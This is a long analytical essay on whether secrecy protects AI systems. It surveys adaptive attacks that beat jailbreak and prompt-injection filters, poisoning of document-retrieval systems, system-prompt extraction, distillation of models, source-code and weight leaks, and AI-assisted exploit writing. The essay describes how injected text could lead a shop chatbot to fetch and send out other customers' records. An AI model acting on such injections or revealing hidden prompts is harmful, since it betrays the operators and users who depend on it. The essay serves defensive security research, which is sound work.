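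Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. With adaptive attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, let through as few as 1% of standard attacks and over 95% of adaptive ones.
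- MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three filters that check the text separately from the model failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks. A fourth, PIGuard, did best of the twelve and still failed against 71%.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could use as much computing power as they liked, and the attacks on the filters used each filter's confidence score as feedback. However, Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who had only limited information about the target systems. On a selected set of cases, the participants succeeded in 100% of them and the automated search in 69%. The 100% is the participants' combined result, and any single participant would have done worse. But if people share what they find, the combined result matters more.

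Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a defence because filters block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Moving a server to an unusual port is useful for the same reason.

### What knowledge of a defence is worth

The attackers who knew the defence also had better methods and more computing power, so the jump from 1% to 95% doesn't show how much they gained from that knowledge alone. One of the twelve defences allows a cleaner comparison.

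MELON guards AI agents against prompt injection by running the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the agent takes the same action both times, that action can't have come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as an injected instruction. The designers relied on attackers not knowing about the dummy task. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore helped, but it stopped only about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

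*Persona Guardrail* (2026) tests a different defence, a filter that compares requests to an AI agent with a list of allowed purposes. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5, attacked the filter with three levels of knowledge. Some attackers knew only the general design, some also knew which model the filter used and how its prompt was laid out, and some had the exact list of purposes. Knowing the model gave no extra help to attackers who already knew that there was a filter. Having the list helped most, but the filter still blocked over 85% of the strongest model's attacks. In all other cases it detected more than 90%.

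The developers tested their own product, so someone else needs to repeat the test. The results suggest that some secrets within a defence can matter much more than others, and that a company could reveal its general design while keeping the list private. But neither success rate is low enough to protect the model. Over ten independent attempts, an attacker with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, and one with a 15% rate has an 80% chance.

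Other defences fail once an attacker who knows the rules adapts to them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, where attackers can plant false ones. The first layer screens each new document, the second ranks documents by how much the system should trust them, and the third looks for an answer that three language models from different companies agree on. The defence reduced an existing attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

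The researchers then attacked their own defence, knowing exactly what the first layer looked for. They changed how the planted documents were formatted, without touching the false text and without any access to the search system. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time. With no defence, the same attack succeeded 56% of the time. (Disguising the documents seems to have had a price, because the original attack had succeeded 79% of the time against an undefended system.)

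The second and third layers helped little because all three models read the same false documents and often agreed on the same false answer. In one measurement, their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The three layers were not independent of each other, which RAND's higher security levels require them to be.

### When silence about a defence helps

The results so far are about hiding how a defence works. Fenaux and colleagues studied whether a company gains anything by hiding *whether* it has a defence, and their findings are the best experimental evidence in favour of obscurity for AI models.

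They ran nine transfer attacks in a study covering 181 image models, some with defences and some without. Attackers generally did better when their substitute matched the target. A defended substitute worked better against a defended target, and an undefended one against an undefended target. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the target models made the following share of mistakes:

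| | Target has no defence | Target has a defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's substitute has no defence** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Attacker's substitute has a defence** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Fenaux and colleagues treat these numbers as payoffs in a game in which the attacker wants a high number and the defender a low one. If the defender announces its choice, the attacker picks the matching substitute and gets 58.16% against an undefended model or 36.41% against a defended one, so the defender uses a defence.

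If the defender keeps quiet, it can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let *y* be the probability that it does so. The attacker can then expect:

- 58.16*y* + 30.01(1 − *y*) with an undefended substitute
- 34.84*y* + 36.41(1 − *y*) with a defended substitute

The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal. That requires 29.72*y* = 6.40, or *y* = 21.53%. Both expressions then equal 36.07%. Secrecy reduces the attacker's success by 0.34 percentage points, or 17 of the 5,000 pictures in the test.

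Pairing each attack with each of the two image collections gives 18 cases. Secrecy helped in 11 of them, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other 7. It could not have hurt the defender, because in this game a defender who may keep quiet always has at least as many options as one who must announce its choice. The game leaves out the drawbacks of secrecy, such as losing the outside researchers in Park and Park's model.

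When the attacker can choose the best of the nine attacks as well as the substitute, the benefit falls to 0.18 points on ImageNet and disappears on CIFAR-10.

The 0.34 points don't depend on a secret policy. The defender could publish the figure of 21.53%, and the attacker would still get 36.07% with either substitute. Only the defender's current choice of model has to stay secret, and the defender can make that choice at random and change it. The choice is therefore a kind of key, though a tiny one, since an attacker who always guesses "defended" will be right 78% of the time. A company that always uses a defence and never mentions it has no such key, and it gains only while attackers guess wrong.

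For years, researchers measured transfer attacks using only undefended substitute models, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended substitute raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended substitute raised it by 17.19. This mistake protected defended models far more than optimal secrecy would, but the protection disappeared when attackers tried a different substitute.

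Fenaux and colleagues see their result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security in AI. The evidence for that is thin, because the effects they measured are small and come only from image models. They also left out white-box and black-box attacks, reasoning that companies guard their weights and can limit queries. They expect secrecy to help more when the defender can choose among several very different defences. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

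### Secret keys inside a model

A developer can also publish the whole method and have the defence depend on random numbers that only the developer knows. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, show why a fixed method isn't enough. They studied attackers who share a chip with somebody else's image model and use the chip's power consumption to work out what pictures the model is processing. Their experimental defence altered every picture by the same public rule. Attackers who retrained their own models on altered pictures regained much of their lost ability to identify them. The researchers concluded that a robust defence would need changes that are random or that vary with the picture.

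However, randomness alone doesn't give a defence the protection of a secret key. The defence that resized and shifted images at random had about 12,500 possible combinations. Athalye and colleagues didn't know which one it would use next, so they looked for changes that would fool the model under most of them at once. Their altered images fooled it ten times out of ten. In a good cipher, finding one key doesn't help to read messages encrypted with another. For a random defence to offer similar protection, an attack that works against one setting must fail against the others.

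A huge number of possible keys doesn't guarantee this either. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) proposes rearranging the parts of a model in a secret order, so that an attacker who can tamper with the weights won't know which ones to change. A layer with 64 parts has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, equivalent to a 296-bit key. But the paper does not claim cryptographic secrecy, because statistics in the finished model may reveal roughly which parts belong together. It claims only to make attacks take more effort, so the defence is closer to obscurity than to a cipher.

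A recent keyed defence has had at least one test against an informed attacker. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. The system rounds each colour value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret random bit decides whether it rounds up or down. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it is rounded to either 0.37 or 0.41. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and needs a secret bit for each. The system compares how the picture relates to similar ones before and after rounding. Adversarial changes tend to affect the two comparisons differently, so a mismatch suggests that the picture has been altered.

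The detector was right more than 95% of the time against 12 of 13 types of ordinary attack, and 85.7% of the time against the other, blurring. Kaul and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the whole design but not the secret bits, and detection fell to between 84% and 90%. These attackers looked for images that would cause little mismatch across the likely values of the bits, so they didn't have to guess all 3,072. Athalye and colleagues had used much the same method against random resizing.

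The key helped, since most attacks still failed, but the error rate rose from under 5% in most cases to between 10% and 16%. Outsiders may do better, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. The "provable" in the title refers to a mathematical result, which holds under certain assumptions, about the mismatch that adversarial changes cause. It doesn't mean that the paper proves nobody can get round the key.

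Keys can also leak. *SpanKey* (2026) tests a model that works properly only when the user supplies a key. On a set of handwritten digits, the model was right 99.2% of the time with a valid key and 18.3% without one. All valid keys are combinations of a few secret numbers that the developer fixes before training. An attacker who learned those numbers could combine them at random and get 99.2% on the first attempt, so the individual keys would no longer protect the model. The secret numbers are a poor key by Kerckhoffs's standard, because the model is trained around them and replacing them would probably mean training it again.

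### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Tests of keyed defences often assume that the attacker can't experiment on the real system. *SPRINT* (2025), a keyed method for identifying which AI model made an image, assumes that attackers know everything except the key and never see the detector's verdict on their own images. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) makes the same assumption about watermarks, which are patterns in a model's choice of words that let a detector recognise its text. It also measures forgery with a sensible control, in which the same attacker imitates both the pattern he thinks he has learned and a random one. Only the improvement over the random one counts as knowledge of the key.

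The assumption is reasonable for a detector that a company runs privately, but not for a filter on a public chatbot, because anyone can send the chatbot a request and see how it responds.

A company can still limit the number of requests. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated attack needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to tune a single short phrase. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, that would take more than eight months from one account, but less than three days from a hundred. Like the hardware limit on copying weights, this delay doesn't require secrecy.

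Most of these researchers deliberately disregard delay. Athalye and colleagues count a defence that takes one second to beat as equal to one that takes ten seconds. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of computers can beat it in 24 hours. This is the right standard for protection, but 24 hours could matter to a company that notices the attack and can change its filter the same afternoon. The company can't tell from a 95% success rate whether it would have had that long.

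A developer can also limit what attackers learn from each attempt. The automated attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which the developer has little reason to show. It's much harder to hide whether the model answered or refused, since honest users need to know that too.

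## How long can an AI system's prompts, code and weights stay secret?

A language model processes its system prompt together with each user's message, so its answers can reveal the prompt. They can also reveal whether a filter let the request through.

### System prompts

*Just Ask* (2026) tested an AI agent that tries different ways of asking an AI system for its prompt and builds on the ones that work. The agent's targets included five coding and search assistants in real use. The researchers scored how closely the extracted text matched the meaning of the true prompt, with 1 as a perfect match. The agent averaged 0.703, and three earlier methods averaged between 0.420 and 0.606.

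A score of 0.703 doesn't mean that the agent got the full prompt 70% of the time or got 70% of the words. Prompts for coding assistants probably resemble one another, so a good guess would score well above zero. The agent's score of 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI is the firmest result, because anyone can find the true prompt in the published code. Three of the other assistants are closed products, so their scores are harder to check.

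*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that an existing extraction attack did worse when prompts were longer and more structured, and when the product edited the model's output before showing it. But the paper's examples of commercial prompts came from three public collections of leaked prompts, so those had already got out.

Developers can also try to detect attempts to extract the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that gives each message a risk score. It works well on crude attempts in a single message, but less well against attackers who adapt and spread the attempt over a conversation. In *Just Ask*, a defence designed with the attacks in mind reduced the quality of the extracted text by 18.4%, which would lower a score of 0.70 to about 0.57. An attacker could still learn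 a lot from text of that quality.

How much an attacker gains from a system prompt depends on what the developer wrote in it. The prompts in *Just Ask* contained rules against jailbreaks and descriptions of what the content filters cover, which an attacker could use to plan a way past them. A password would be worse, since the attacker could use it immediately. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, tells developers in its guidance *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that they should keep credentials out of it.

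A company can rewrite its prompt in minutes, as it would change a key. Unlike a new key, the new prompt may be revealed by the same questions that revealed the old one. If the old prompt contained a password, the company has to change that too.

### Product code

Users can't usually get a company's source code by asking the model. In 2026, source code got out through a packaging mistake and through stolen logins.

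On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a source map. Companies usually compress such programs before publishing them, which makes the code hard to read. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) reports that 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files were exposed. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved (Dunya News, *Anthropic releases part of AI tool source code in 'error'*). The company had exposed an earlier version's code in February 2025.

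Anthropic couldn't make the leaked code secret again. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that the company sent legal notices demanding the removal of copies on GitHub. But within hours, a developer had used an AI tool to rebuild the core of the program in another language. It's unclear whether copyright law covers such a rewrite.

The leak certainly exposed unreleased features to competitors, and Botmonster Tech reports that it also exposed Anthropic's defences against rivals who train models on Claude's answers. *'Biggest AI leak of 2026'?* (Business Today, 2026) says that the leak also included system prompts, but no model weights or user data. It warns that malicious actors could learn how such agents are secured, and Shrivastava says that every competitor got a free engineering education, but both claims are predictions. The leak also revealed less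 than its size suggests, because independent developers had already reverse engineered part of the program, according to Dunya News. Customers run Claude Code on their own computers, so they could always reverse engineer it.

In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP copied about 3,800 internal repositories (folders of code and its history) belonging to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many companies keep their code. A GitHub employee had installed a poisoned add-on for a programming editor. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that the poisoned version was available for only 18 minutes on May 18. By the time GitHub detected the intrusion the next day, the group had already copied the repositories.

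The group offered the stolen repositories for sale at $50,000 or more, or at least about $13 each, according to Kamel (2026), in *GitHub Confirms Major Breach; Around 3,800 Repositories Affected*. They reportedly included code for Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant. GitHub found no evidence that the thieves had reached customer information stored elsewhere, but iTnews' *GitHub compromised, allegedly by TeamPCP* (2026) quotes a GitHub spokesperson as saying that some of the internal repositories contain excerpts from customer support conversations. The theft is certain, but it is not known whether anyone has found a flaw in the stolen code and used it.

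GitHub replaced its critical passwords and keys. This works because its computers check them each time somebody logs in and reject the old ones. A thief can still read a stolen file of source code because opening it requires no such check.

AI companies have had similar break-ins. *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* (Jacobs, 2026) names OpenAI and Mistral AI among those affected by TeamPCP's campaigns. In October, hackers used stolen credentials to take source code from Meta's repositories, along with personal data on 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States, according to *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026).

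The most worrying case for an AI developer did the least harm, because the intruders were security researchers looking for a reward. In July 2026, a team from the company Hacktron broke into the server that ran OpenAI's discussion forum through a flaw in another company's software. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the server held login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, and that some that belonged to OpenAI employees also worked on ChatGPT. Through an employee's account, the researchers could read files in a repository that people familiar with OpenAI say contains its algorithmic secrets.

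The researchers said they stopped when they realised how sensitive the data were. They left a suggested change to a documentation file as proof, which OpenAI did not accept. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. Outsiders could therefore reach the code, and a spy who got in the same way would have had no reason to stop. These findings don't establish that anybody stole the techniques in the code.

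Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* says that OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid a $6,500 bounty. TeamPCP was asking nearly eight times as much for GitHub's code. The asking price doesn't show that anyone paid that much, but the gap fits Park and Park's assumption that bad hackers have more to gain than good ones.

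Fixing the wider problems took much more effort. After this intrusion and another security incident that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to defence and that they "found a number of serious issues". Those flaws had presumably already existed in code that outsiders weren't supposed to see.

### Copying a model through its answers

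A company can't keep a model's behaviour secret while selling access to the model. Customers can also use the model's answers to learn things the company didn't mean to disclose, sometimes including part of the weights.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that a model's outputs can reveal information about its weights. The last layer of a language model takes a list of *h* numbers and turns it into a score for every word or word fragment the model might write next. There may be tens of thousands of these scores, but because the layer calculates them all from *h* numbers, they can vary in only *h* independent ways. For example, suppose a model has three possible words and *h* = 2. If its three scores are plotted as a point in space, the points for all its answers will lie on one flat sheet. Anyone who collects enough points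 can see that the sheet has two dimensions and how it is tilted, which depends on the weights of the last layer.

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and found that the hidden dimension *h* was 1,024 for one and 2,048 for the other. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more important product at the time, would cost under $2,000. Nobody could have run either model with that layer alone, since it was one of many. OpenAI and Google changed what their services returned to customers, which made the method harder to use.

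However, a rival who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its weights. They can collect many of its answers and train their own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model usually breaks the terms of service.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, for distillation campaigns run through fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describe Anthropic's later claims about Alibaba.

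| Whom Anthropic blamed | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 on the busiest day | Over 151 million |

(The last two rows overlap in time, so adding them together might count some exchanges twice.)

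In the second row, each account sent an average of about 26 requests a day, no more than a busy customer might send. On the busiest day in the third row, the accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in total, an average of about 860 each. A limit of 1,000 requests a day per account would have stopped neither campaign. Anthropic says it recognised the copying from patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and huge numbers of near-identical requests. New accounts replaced the ones it banned.

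These are one company's figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also used them to argue for export controls that would hurt those competitors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the allegations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Even if the figures are right, they count what left Anthropic's systems and don't measure how much the rivals' models improved. Anthropic's warning that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards is a prediction.

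People copying a model particularly want its reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, because it shows how the model solves a problem. Developers often hide this working from users, partly to make copying harder. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign, first seen in early July, whose operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model. They did this without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

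Researchers at Xint later found another route, a flaw in how OpenAI's system condenses long conversations that let them move reasoning from one model to another (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). Townsend says this could make copying cheaper, but that possibility is not evidence that anyone has built a rival this way.

There is some evidence that a developer can limit copying of its model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new methods have reduced the data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* lists several of these methods. Anthropic now separates reasoning more strictly between conversations and accounts, filters suspicious requests, and charges for some of the requests it blocks. It has banned some accounts less than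 two hours into a copying campaign.

At the new rate, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as long to collect the same amount of reasoning. Copying that once took three months would take between two and a half and 25 years, by which time the model would be long out of date. Delay on that scale is nearly as good as protection, if it lasts. The evidence so far comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will keep working against new methods. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean many blocked requests from honest customers, who may have to pay for some of them.

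None of this does much to protect answers that honest customers have already received. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. Banning fraudulent accounts can't stop these sales, and once a buyer has read the logs or trained a model on them, the company can't undo that.

### Weights

There is no well-documented public case of outsiders breaking into a leading AI company and stealing the weights of its best model. The repository that Hacktron's researchers reached probably didn't hold any weights, according to the people who described it to the *Wall Street Journal*. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because few thefts by states become public, according to RAND's experts.

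The confirmed leaks are older, and they started with people who had permission to hold a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared online without explanation. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was a version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

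A company can't recall a copied model for the same reason that GitHub can't recall its code. Running a model means multiplying numbers, which any computer that holds them can do without the developer's permission. The developer could build in a permission check, but a thief who has the weights can run them with software that leaves it out. Encryption protects the weights better, because an encrypted file is useless anywhere without the key. However, the computers that run the model have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the developer also has to guard those computers.

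The commercial value of stolen weights can fade quickly. Five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta was giving away the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone, and the leaked models had lost most of their commercial value. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous because a better model has come out, so its developer would have to keep the weights secret for as long as the information in them is dangerous, which may be decades.

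### If this were published tomorrow, what would still stop an attacker?

Before a leak, a developer can ask what would still stop an attacker if any hidden part of the system were published. The answer should be something specific, such as a password the attacker doesn't have or a computer that will reject his request. The need to know where to look doesn't count, because he would know that after publication.

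Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot that can look up orders. Its system prompt contains a hidden instruction never to reveal one customer's data to another. The chatbot can retrieve any record in the shop's database.

If somebody publishes the prompt, only the model's tendency to obey the instruction is left to stop an attacker. That tendency is still useful, since most customers will never try to get round the instruction, and the instruction also prevents accidents. But an attacker can try as often as the shop lets him, so even a small chance of success per attempt adds up, and most of the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran had a very high chance of success. Keeping the instruction secret may delay the attacker at the start, but the extraction experiments suggest that the delay will be short.

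Now suppose the shop moves the rule out of the prompt. When a customer logs in, the database checks who he is and gives the chatbot only his own orders. The shop can publish this rule in full. An attacker who gets the model to ignore all its instructions will see only his own order history, because the model has no one else's. To see another customer's orders, he needs that customer's login, a key that the shop can replace if he steals it. Cobalt, a security testing company, similarly advises developers to keep sensitive data, including user roles and permissions, out of the prompt and to enforce security controls independently of it.

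The access rule can still fail if the shop's programmers made a mistake in it, and publishing the code would help an attacker find the mistake. One of OpenAI's access rules, for example, let a token from the discussion forum work on ChatGPT. The rule also doesn't protect customers' records when an employee who is allowed to see every order uses the same chatbot. If the employee asks it to summarise a complaint that contains a prompt injection, the injection could make the model fetch other customers' records using the employee's access and send them outside the company. To prevent this, the shop would need a second rule, such as one that stops the chatbot from sending anything outside the company until a person approves it.

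Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code. It said the files contained no credentials, which would mean nobody could use them to log in as somebody else. But a customer with readable code can change any check that runs only on his own computer, just as users could change the hidden form fields that web developers once trusted.

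## What changes when attackers have AI help?

The bank processors that Anderson described went about twenty years without a published attack, largely because few outsiders had looked at them. Many other hidden systems have probably stayed safe for the same reason. People who can take apart an unfamiliar product and find a flaw in it are rare and expensive to hire, and they can't study everything.

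According to the argument that AI undermines obscurity, much obscurity worked because expert attention was scarce, and AI makes that attention cheap. The extra cost of uncovering a system, *k* in the cost model, therefore falls, and opportunists who had given up on hidden systems return. Defences that were only tedious to overcome lose the most. If AI cuts the hypothetical opportunist's research costs from $300 to $30, he expects to make $70 from a single website and no longer needs ten identical ones.

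The first step is the least disputed, while the others need more evidence. LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, quotes a team of defenders who say expert bug-hunting is effective but slow, and limited by the number of people who can do it. They add that computers couldn't do this work at all a few months earlier and now excel at it. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, predicted that coding agents would soon change the economics of writing exploits.

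### Reading a program without its source code

Most commercial software reaches customers in compiled form. A compiler turns the source code into instructions for a processor and discards most of the names and comments that help people understand it, so only the maker has a version that is easy to read. A reverse engineer can recover something like the source code with a tool called a decompiler, but may need weeks to work out what the program does.

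In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and initially gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using the model on closed-source products. The model reconstructed plausible source code from a compiled program. The researchers then gave it both versions and asked it to look for flaws in the reconstructed code and check them against the original program. They say it found ways to crash servers remotely, take full control of smartphones, and give ordinary desktop users administrator powers.

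Outsiders couldn't check these claims in April, because the makers hadn't yet fixed the flaws. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of two of their reports, so people can later confirm that the reports existed at the time. But they give no success rate for closed programs and no rate of false alarms. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, but that figure isn't limited to closed programs and doesn't measure false alarms.

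False alarms are easier to weed out when the source code is available, since a tester can rebuild the program with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a post from no later than March 2026, describes one person's informal, independent attempt to have Claude attack some compiled image-parsing programs, which produced no meaningful results. In one false alarm, Claude reported that a program could overwrite an existing file when the user chose an option intended to do that. The test used an earlier model. A few months later, newer models helped the Hacktron team break into several large companies through an image parser.

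Companies other than Anthropic have also used AI to find software flaws. In September 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated a worm that spreads between phones through WeChat calls, even if nobody answers. WeChat's source code is not public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Calif says its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif says such a worm used to take a larger team months. JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code, says OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in a product that JFrog's customers run themselves.

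These reports all describe successes, and none gives the number of failed attempts. The best available success rates on compiled programs come from an easier task, in which the attacker already knows roughly where to look.

### Working backwards from a fix

When a company releases a fix for a flaw, it also reveals where the flaw is, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Computers that haven't installed the update are still vulnerable, and their main protection is the work an attacker must do to turn that comparison into an exploit.

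Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much of this work Anthropic's models could do. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that dated from after the models' training data ended. For each flaw, a model received what an attacker could get on the day of the fix: the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's short notice, the public list of function names and the output of a decompiler. It had three attempts, as an ordinary user on a test computer with no network access. It first had to trigger the flaw to crash the computer, then take full control of it.

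The researchers ran a similar test on 18 fixes to Firefox, whose source code is public. In this test, a full exploit meant escaping the restricted environment where the browser runs a website's code.

| | Firefox: source code available | Windows: compiled files only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited | 8 | 8 |
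| Time until its first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws that Opus 4.8 triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Flaws that Opus 4.8 fully exploited | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows flaws, so lacking the Windows source code made surprisingly little difference. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different kinds of flaw, and the models received Microsoft's notices for Windows but no equivalent for Firefox. Windows is also less obscure than many closed products, since Microsoft publishes its function names.

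The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. An attacker in RAND's second grade, with a budget of $10,000, could afford five. But the fees don't include the labour of building the test system, and Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards. The Windows exploits also work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer, and the Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs website code. A real attacker would still have to find victims, get the exploit to them and avoid detection.

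The results look worse for defenders when compared with how long updates take. Schwartau's rule still applies, but the defender has nothing to detect because he published the fix himself, so the barrier has to hold until customers install the fix. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the update. For Firefox, fixes appeared in the public code a median of 19 days before their release to users, and the first exploit took just under an hour.

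Microsoft also tells customers how likely it thinks each flaw is to be exploited. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one rated "unlikely". Triggering a flaw does not mean an attacker can exploit it, so most of the ratings may have been reasonable. But such a rating is partly a guess at *k* for human experts, and it will be too reassuring if attackers no longer need those experts.

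Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's fixes into exploits in a single afternoon. The Firefox exploits took about twelve hours, and more than half of the fixes in each test produced no exploit. However, an attacker can choose the flaws that do yield exploits, and one may be enough.

### Quiet fixes and rumours

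When open-source developers fix a security flaw, everyone can see the change, so they often don't say why they made it. The fix then looks like any of thousands of routine edits, and only a few trusted people know that it matters. This small, temporary use of obscurity works as long as nobody checks the routine edits.

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI is a confirmed case of AI finding such a fix. The discussion forum's software used libheif, an open-source library that decodes images. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the library's developers had changed the faulty code the previous year without labelling the change as a security fix. The team thinks this may be why Debian, the version of Linux the forum software ran on, kept supplying the faulty version. On July 23, 2026, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed library, and it found that some security fixes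 were missing.

If that is right, silence hid the flaw from the people who would have installed the fix, but not from an attacker with AI. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked the official notices and found that the flaw had received a number in CVE, the public register of known flaws, on May 19, two months before the break-in. Both accounts could be true if the fix was silent at first and the register entry came later. By July, though, Debian's delay was at least partly ordinary slowness, and it issued an update on August 8. Cornelißen also points out that a scan of the forum software's own list of components would have missed libheif, which wasn't listed because another program had brought it in.

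In a second case, developers published a proposed fix on August 14, 2026, for a flaw in a web-server library written in the programming language OCaml, according to the dates in OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). The flaw could make a server hand over files that it wasn't supposed to share. The finished release followed six days later. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, reported that his website was receiving requests that tried this kind of attack within about ten minutes. According to Willison (2026), he had thought a release within a week or two was reasonable.

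Madhavapeddy then tested whether an attacker would have needed the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

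Nobody has confirmed that the people who sent the requests used AI. A simple script can watch a public repository and send standard attacks, and such requests are common in automated scans of the web. Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence of what AI can do, but he already knew the answer when he wrote the hint. A stranger following rumours would waste time on many that led nowhere, though that might not matter much at a minute each.

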